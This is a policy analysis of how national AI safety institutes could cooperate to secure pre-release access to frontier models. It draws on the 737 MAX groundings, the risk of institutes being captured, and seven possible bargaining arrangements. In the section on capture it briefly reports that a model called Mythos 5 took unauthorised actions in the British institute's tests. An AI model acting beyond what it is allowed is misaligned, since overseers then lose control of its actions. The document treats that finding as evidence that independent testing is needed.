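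China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX 8, ordering Chinese airlines on 11 March 2019 to stop flying all 96 of theirs. Indonesia announced a halt the same day, while European regulators were still saying it was too soon to act, according to Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019). EASA suspended flights on the evening of 12 March. Its *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019) lists no foreign directive behind the order, so the agency acted without waiting for an American one. The FAA replied that it saw no evidence to justify a grounding, according to AirlineRatings' *Europe, US at odds over 737 MAX groundings*. Canada and the United States grounded the aircraft on 13 March.

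China may have had motives other than safety for grounding the planes. Fortune noted that people were discussing Boeing orders as a possible part of a trade deal between China and the United States. But the grounding protected Chinese passengers whatever the motive, and the case suggests that it helps to have at least one authority whose interests differ from those of the company and its home regulator. China could act without Washington's permission in 2019 because it controlled its own airspace.

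EASA then did its own review of the aircraft, which took about 20 experts some 20 months, according to EASA (2020). They checked Boeing's proposed corrections and examined the rest of the flight control system for weaknesses like the one in MCAS. There they found that a failure in one bundle of wires could also force the nose down, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could fly again in Europe.

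The two regulators required the same changes to the aircraft. EASA also allowed crews to silence a warning device that had gone off by mistake, and temporarily barred them from using the autopilot for certain precision landings. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. EASA's review was not fully independent, because the pandemic restricted its pilots' use of Boeing's simulator and it relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure. The claim that EASA worked free of political and economic pressure comes from the agency itself.

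Two authorities approved the 737 MAX before the crashes, but both relied on Boeing's account of its own design. EASA later found shortcomings in Boeing's safety assessment and in its assumptions about how pilots would react. As in the probability example, a shared cause made both safeguards fail together, and this did not require capture. AI institutes have the same weakness whenever they accept a developer's description of what is new in a model and spend their few days testing that.

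EASA could recover because it had the staff to do its own review and the power to keep the aircraft out of Europe until it was satisfied. The British institute arguably has the staff to review models itself, but no member outside the EU has the power to keep a model off the market, and even the EU's AI Office has a doubtful claim to see a model before its release.

### Evidence of capture among AI institutes

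There is no public evidence that a developer has made an AI institute change or withhold a finding, but there is good evidence that developers could try. The AI Security Institute says its work with Anthropic and OpenAI requires in-depth access, including to details of safeguards that the public can't see. Rost rates the institute's accountability as "adequate", largely because it publishes reports and its testing software, but rates its ability to correct developers as "failing". He acknowledges that these are one analyst's judgements. They describe how exposed the institute is to pressure and don't establish that it has given way.

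The British institute's conduct is evidence against capture by developers. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and it reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in the institute's own tests that summer. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, reports that staff privately worry about new models and that many want governments to intervene more. Such views are unusual in a captured regulator, but strict non-disclosure agreements keep staff from voicing them publicly, and the column names nobody.

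The personal ties are real, but in the best-known case, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, dealt with the conflict of interest by selling his early stake in Anthropic after he joined. He gave up a great deal of money, since the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026.

A later case troubled Parliament more. Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's adviser on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him step aside from particular decisions. ARIA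 doesn't test models, and Onwurah didn't claim that Clifford influenced the institute. But the case shows how easily people move between advising the British government on AI and representing a company that the institute tests.

Retaliation is also only a suspicion, though the timing could suggest it. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute soon after the institute had reported on Mythos 5's behaviour. American policy explains the decision better, because the model went only to American organisations, and a developer retaliating against one tester had no need to exclude every other country.

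People suspect the US government, more than the companies being tested, of influencing the American center's findings, but no one has identified a finding that officials changed.

The absence of known cases of capture at the institutes is weak reassurance, because a softened finding would leave little trace. In the WhatsApp case, outsiders can measure how much the other authorities influenced Ireland's regulator because the Board published the proposed fine and the objections to it. AI institutes publish at most their finished reports, not the first drafts or the developers' comments on them.

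## Arrangements between joint and separate bargaining

The Network's members could cooperate on access without appointing a single negotiator. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a think-tank report funded by Microsoft and published before the Network's first meeting that year, recommends starting with a few specific projects, such as a research agenda, and warns that the law may stop institutes from sharing sensitive information about models. At least seven arrangements fall between such limited projects and a joint negotiator, and some of them work only in combination.

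### Shared minimum terms

Members could publish a list of minimum terms and leave each institute to negotiate its own contract. Suppose the list included 20 business days of access to a new model, a helpful-only version as well as the final one, and the right to publish conclusions once the developer had removed trade secrets and dangerous details. Before the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, the British institute would have sent that list to Anthropic, and the Canadian institute could have done the same on the same day. Each would then have negotiated separately and accepted the best terms it could get.

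The list would help the weaker institutes most. An official in Ottawa who can't see London's contract could at least show that nine other members consider 20 days normal. But if the developer refused Ottawa's request, it would still lose only Ottawa's test, because no other institute has promised to withhold its own. Developers could also treat the minimum as a maximum. If the British institute wanted six weeks, the company could reply that the institute's own government had called four weeks enough.

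Developers would object to the 20 business days, which would have taken up a third of the twelve weeks between Anthropic's releases of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1. The American government might object to the right to publish, because its own center has stopped publishing reports on models. Nobody should object that the list gives away secrets, since *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommends that the two institutes share evaluation standards with the whole Network by default. The list would have changed nothing in September 2026, because the White House wanted American testers to finish before the British institute had a model.

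### Equal treatment

A stricter arrangement is based on trade agreements in which countries promise each other terms no worse than they give anyone else. Each institute's contract would entitle it to any deeper access, or more time with a model, that the developer gave another institute. If OpenAI gave the UK institute five weeks with its next model, the South Korean institute could claim five weeks too.

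Requiring a developer to match its offers across institutes makes it harder to break up joint bargaining with a private offer. In the earlier example of two interchangeable institutes, London and Ottawa get 2.5 each by bargaining jointly, and the developer can tempt London away with 3. If it had to match that offer for Ottawa, it would keep 4 of the 10, less than the 5 it keeps under the joint deal.

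The clause has a gap, though, because a developer that gives Ottawa no access has no terms to match. It could offer London 2.75 and keep 5.25 of the 8 that one test is worth. London and the developer would both gain, while Ottawa would get nothing instead of the 1 it would have received without the clause. The clause therefore has to count a refusal of access as the worst possible terms.

Equal treatment would also make developers more likely to refuse requests. If the British institute asked for another week, the company would have to consider giving ten institutes the same extra week. Britain would have the most to lose. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, report that its institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Mythos. They regard this access as a source of national security and growth, and note that an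 industry of more than 12,500 people who check AI systems has grown up around the institute. By November, however, Cavanaugh and Camilleri were arguing that the institute could no longer count on privileged access and should develop other work, such as supporting private testing firms. If they are right, Britain would lose less from equal treatment than its early access to Mythos suggests.

Under a clause that compared foreign institutes only with one another, Anthropic could have withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute without breaking it, because nobody outside the United States had the model. Withholding it would have broken a clause that also covered American testers, but Anthropic would probably have chosen to break the clause rather than defy the White House.

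### One test with shared results

Scale AI, an American company whose research arm designs tests for AI models, made an agreement with the American institute before the institute changed its name in June 2025. They would develop tests together, and Scale would run them. A developer could have its model tested once and share the results with the Network's institutes "if desired". Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities, and it hoped to set up similar programmes with other Network members.

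The words "if desired" would let a developer see a bad score and keep it to itself, so the institutes could receive a flattering selection of scores. They would learn more if the developer had to decide before the test whether to share the results. Scale's examples of test subjects were maths, reasoning and coding, whereas institutes most need special access for tests on weapons and hacking.

An institute could also do the testing. For example, the British institute could test the next Claude model and send its findings to the other nine members. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) propose secure channels for this, like those that governments' financial investigators use to exchange information. They point out that sharing would keep every institute informed even if only some had access, but that companies might then be less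 willing to let anyone test. The British government has already promised to share with allies some results that it can't discuss publicly (Kyle, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

The institutes that receive results save money but lose bargaining power, since the developer can tell the Korean institute, for example, to get results from the British one. They also have no way to catch a mistake. The British and American institutes were able to disagree about o1's hacking skills in 2024 only because both had tested it. Thurnherr warns that too much sharing could also lead to a "monoculture" in research. The AI Act's confidentiality rules would make it harder for the EU's AI Office to pass on results than to receive them. In September the British institute would have needed the American center's results, and the government that was keeping the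 models from it would have had to approve sharing them.

### A lead institute

The members could appoint a lead institute for each developer or each risk to negotiate and test for the rest. If they divided the work by risk, OpenAI would deal with the British institute about the hacking risks of its next model and with the Singaporean institute about fraud by AI agents, and both institutes would report to the other members. If they divided it by developer, the British institute might take OpenAI and the French institute might take Mistral. A lead for one developer would get to know the company well, but a company that won over its lead could hide problems of every kind. Leads for separate risks would each see only part of the model.

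CSIS recommends that members consider specialising, so that those with more expertise, staff and money do more of the Network's work. It thinks the members that contribute most should lead, and doubts that rotation works, because a rotating leader can be ineffectual and favour its own country. Adan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the Network's secretariat would have permanent seats, probably for the British and American institutes, and one to three rotating seats for other members.

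Rotating the lead role among institutes gives a developer less reason to cultivate the lead, but each lead takes its knowledge with it when its term ends. The British institute spent months in 2025 learning how OpenAI's safeguards worked, and a lead on a one-year term would have to hand over the role soon after that.

A lead institute can bring more skill to the talks than most members could alone, and developers might welcome a single contact. The smaller members would have the best reason to object, because they couldn't challenge a lead's decisions the way other authorities challenged Ireland's in the WhatsApp case.

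The British institute may become a lead without anyone choosing it. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered its expertise to other countries. 10 Downing Street says the Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but doesn't give the institute's share. If the other members had been relying on London for access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in September, the White House's request would have cut them all off at once.

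### Joint teams with separate conclusions

Several institutes could send testers to one team, which would test the model during a single access period, and each institute would then write its own report. The British and American institutes drew separate conclusions from their joint tests in 2024, but they did not form a joint team. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, recommends joint exercises and staff exchanges, which would be a step towards such a team.

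Testers from London, Ottawa and Canberra might spend three weeks testing the next Claude model at Anthropic's offices and share their logs. Anthropic would have to set up access and answer each technical question only once, so it could no longer refuse the Canadians on the grounds that they would take up too much staff time. The team could start quickly if its members already used the same software. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software.

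This arrangement protects the institutes' independence better than a lead does. If a developer persuaded one institute to leave out a result, the others would have seen the same logs and could publish it. But they would also share any blind spot in the tests, and a small institute might defer to the people who wrote the software. The American government would probably object because its center can test models in classified environments, which most foreign colleagues could not enter. In September, the British members of a joint team would have had to wait until the Americans had finished testing.

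### Refusing together

Members could promise to refuse access to a model while its developer shuts any of them out. This adds the most leverage. With two interchangeable institutes and separate contracts, a developer that refuses Ottawa loses 2, but if London then refuses access too, the developer loses all 10.

The promise would be very hard to keep. With Mythos, the British institute would have had to wait five months, until ENISA began testing in September. Anthropic would have known that no British government could accept such a delay, and would probably have waited for Britain to give in.

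Members might keep a weaker promise for longer, under which they would go on testing but not let the developer mention their tests at launch while another member had no access. Their governments would still learn what they needed to know, but the developer would lose the public endorsement. That loss might not hurt the developer much, because it could cite METR or another private evaluator instead.

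The White House request also shows how much depends on whether the United States takes part. Washington would be unlikely to sign a promise that bound the American center, because it would have required the center to stop testing the new OpenAI and Anthropic models until London could test them too. A refusal by the other members alone would have suited the White House.

Some countries could bargain jointly without the United States. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports calls for such a group, which Canada might lead. In the same week in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition at the G7 summit. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* also supports a collective effort, but a modest one that preserves the members' choices and bargaining power.

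An analysis published by Uppsala University (2026) considers a partnership of democracies that would build its own models and guarantee its members access to them. The members would depend less on American products, but testing their own models wouldn't show them what OpenAI's next model could do.

### A public record of access

For each major model, the institutes could publish who asked for access, whom the developer refused, and which version each of the others got and for how long. Such a record for Fable 5 would have shown how many days the British institute had access, which Anthropic left out of its launch announcement.

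The record would barely reduce the institutes' independence, and other arrangements depend on it. The South Korean institute can't claim equal treatment without knowing what the UK institute got, and a group can't punish a member for a private deal it doesn't know about. The record might also expose retaliation by developers. If an institute gets one short testing window after a critical report, that proves little, since the launch schedule might explain it, but short windows over four or five releases would be harder to explain.

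Developers would not want the record to reveal models they had yet to announce, so the institutes would have to publish each entry on the day the model was released. British ministers have already declined to give a running commentary on their institute's access. Some institutes might also dislike a public list of the companies that had turned them down. The rules would have to define a refusal, because a company might not reply. Ten working days without an answer might be a fair limit.

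When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the record would have shown that the British institute had not tested it, about a week before the Financial Times reported this. The record could also have included Anthropic's reason, which the company had not given the institute, according to NDTV Profit. The institute still would not have had the model, but ministers might have had to press Washington sooner.

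### The seven compared

| Arrangement | Leverage it adds | Independence it costs | Likely objectors | Effect in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared minimum terms | A little, mostly for weaker institutes | Almost none | Developers, the US | None |
| Equal treatment | Blocks private offers, but makes developers resist each request | Little | Britain, developers | Probably none |
| One test with shared results | Less than none for institutes that only receive results | A lot | Developers | Helpful only if Washington agreed to share |
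| Lead institute | Some, from a more skilled negotiator | The most | Smaller members | Worse if London was the lead |
| Joint teams, separate conclusions | Some, by saving developers work | Some, because the evidence is shared | The US | British testers wait outside |
| Refusing together | The most, if members keep the promise | A lot, because one member's exclusion binds all | Britain, the US | None, or fewer tests |
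| Public record | A little, but makes other promises enforceable | Almost none | Developers, British ministers | Earlier publicity |

None of the seven arrangements would have stopped the White House from making its request. The public record needs the least agreement, because the British institute could start it alone by publishing its own entries, if its confidentiality terms allow it.

### More testers, more leaks

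A developer can object to most of these arrangements on security grounds. Thurnherr notes that sharing information with more people makes a leak more likely. A rival state that obtained a model's weights could catch up with the leading companies, and criminals could use the model without safeguards. Even test results can point others towards abilities they hadn't thought to look for. A company that feared such leaks might stop cooperating with the institute it already trusted.

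Thurnherr advises the British and American institutes not to give the whole Network either pre-deployment access or test results before a model's release, though they might share these with particular allies. She would decide case by case whether to share results after release. On that advice, equal treatment and refusing together would be too risky for now, but sharing results after release could be acceptable.

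An institute doesn't need to hold a model's weights to test it. If ten institutes test through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers, none of them has a copy that could be stolen. Someone who stole a tester's login for a helpful-only version could still use the model without its safeguards. But the developer can cancel a login within minutes, while it can't get stolen weights back.

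Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Geoffrey Irving, formerly the British institute's chief scientist, thinks the AI companies' own defences are too weak to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping the institutes out would protect a model less than developers suggest.

Suppose a hostile state has a 20 per cent chance of stealing a model from its developer, and each institute with a copy adds an independent 1 per cent chance. With one institute, the risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.99, or about 21 per cent. With ten, it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.99^10, or about 28 per cent. Most of the risk comes from the developer, as Irving suggests, but the nine extra copies still add about 7 percentage points. If the developer's own security were perfect, going from one institute to ten would raise the risk from 1 per cent to nearly 10, so the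 objection gets stronger as developers' security improves.

Adan and colleagues would limit the most sensitive methods to institutes whose governments already share intelligence. Four members of the Network, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so the limit would exclude the other six. It would answer much of the security objection but wouldn't guarantee access, because the White House asked companies to withhold their models from Britain's institute even though Britain was a Five Eyes member.

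### Plans for common standards

The British government wants to use its G20 presidency to pursue common rules on AI. In September 2026 Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would seek a single set of principles and standards to ensure "the transparency and access we need" (*UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*, NDTV, 2026). His office said officials had told AI leaders that Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models (*UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*, Otago Daily Times). Burnham's model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups settled principles for each country to put into practice (*Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, ABC Color, 2026).

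A G20 arrangement would be close to shared minimum terms with separate contracts, but with a different group of governments. China and Russia belong to the G20, while Singapore and Kenya, both members of the Network, have no seats of their own. The United States is unlikely to promise early access to American models to a group that includes China and Russia, so any agreement on access would probably stay general.

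By the end of November the plan was called the Manchester Compact and had four aims. Humans should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public. The independent experts could be private evaluators, and 10 Downing Street's list doesn't mention pre-deployment access for institutes, although Burnham had spoken of "access" in September. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) notes that the compact is so far only a proposal, so his government could still add it.

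Leaders are due to consider the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is giving international agreement priority over a dedicated AI law at home. The institute may well therefore spend 2027 without a legal right to demand a model. President Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence", and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* predicts that the G20 plan will remain a point of contention.

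*OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that on 21 September, three days before Politico reported the White House's request, OpenAI called on the United States to lead work on global technical standards for frontier AI. These would cover how to measure AI's part in developing new AI, how humans should oversee that work, how to classify and report incidents, and how to judge whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI said the standards should not automatically become requirements for licences or approval before release, and that each government should decide how to use them.

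Such standards would make institutes' results easier to compare but would not entitle any institute to see a model. If the US government led the work, it would have the most influence over the rules, even though it had asked companies to keep models from the UK. At least one developer has been less wary of compulsion. Around the time of the Network's first meeting in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported mandatory tests of advanced AI systems, TIME reported.

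Rai also describes talks between OpenAI and Anthropic about testing each other's models. Each would use the other's commercial products through an interface and keep none of the data. The plan covers only models already on sale, so it wouldn't replace an institute's test before release. But it would give both companies another outside test to cite, from a competitor with good reason to look hard for faults.
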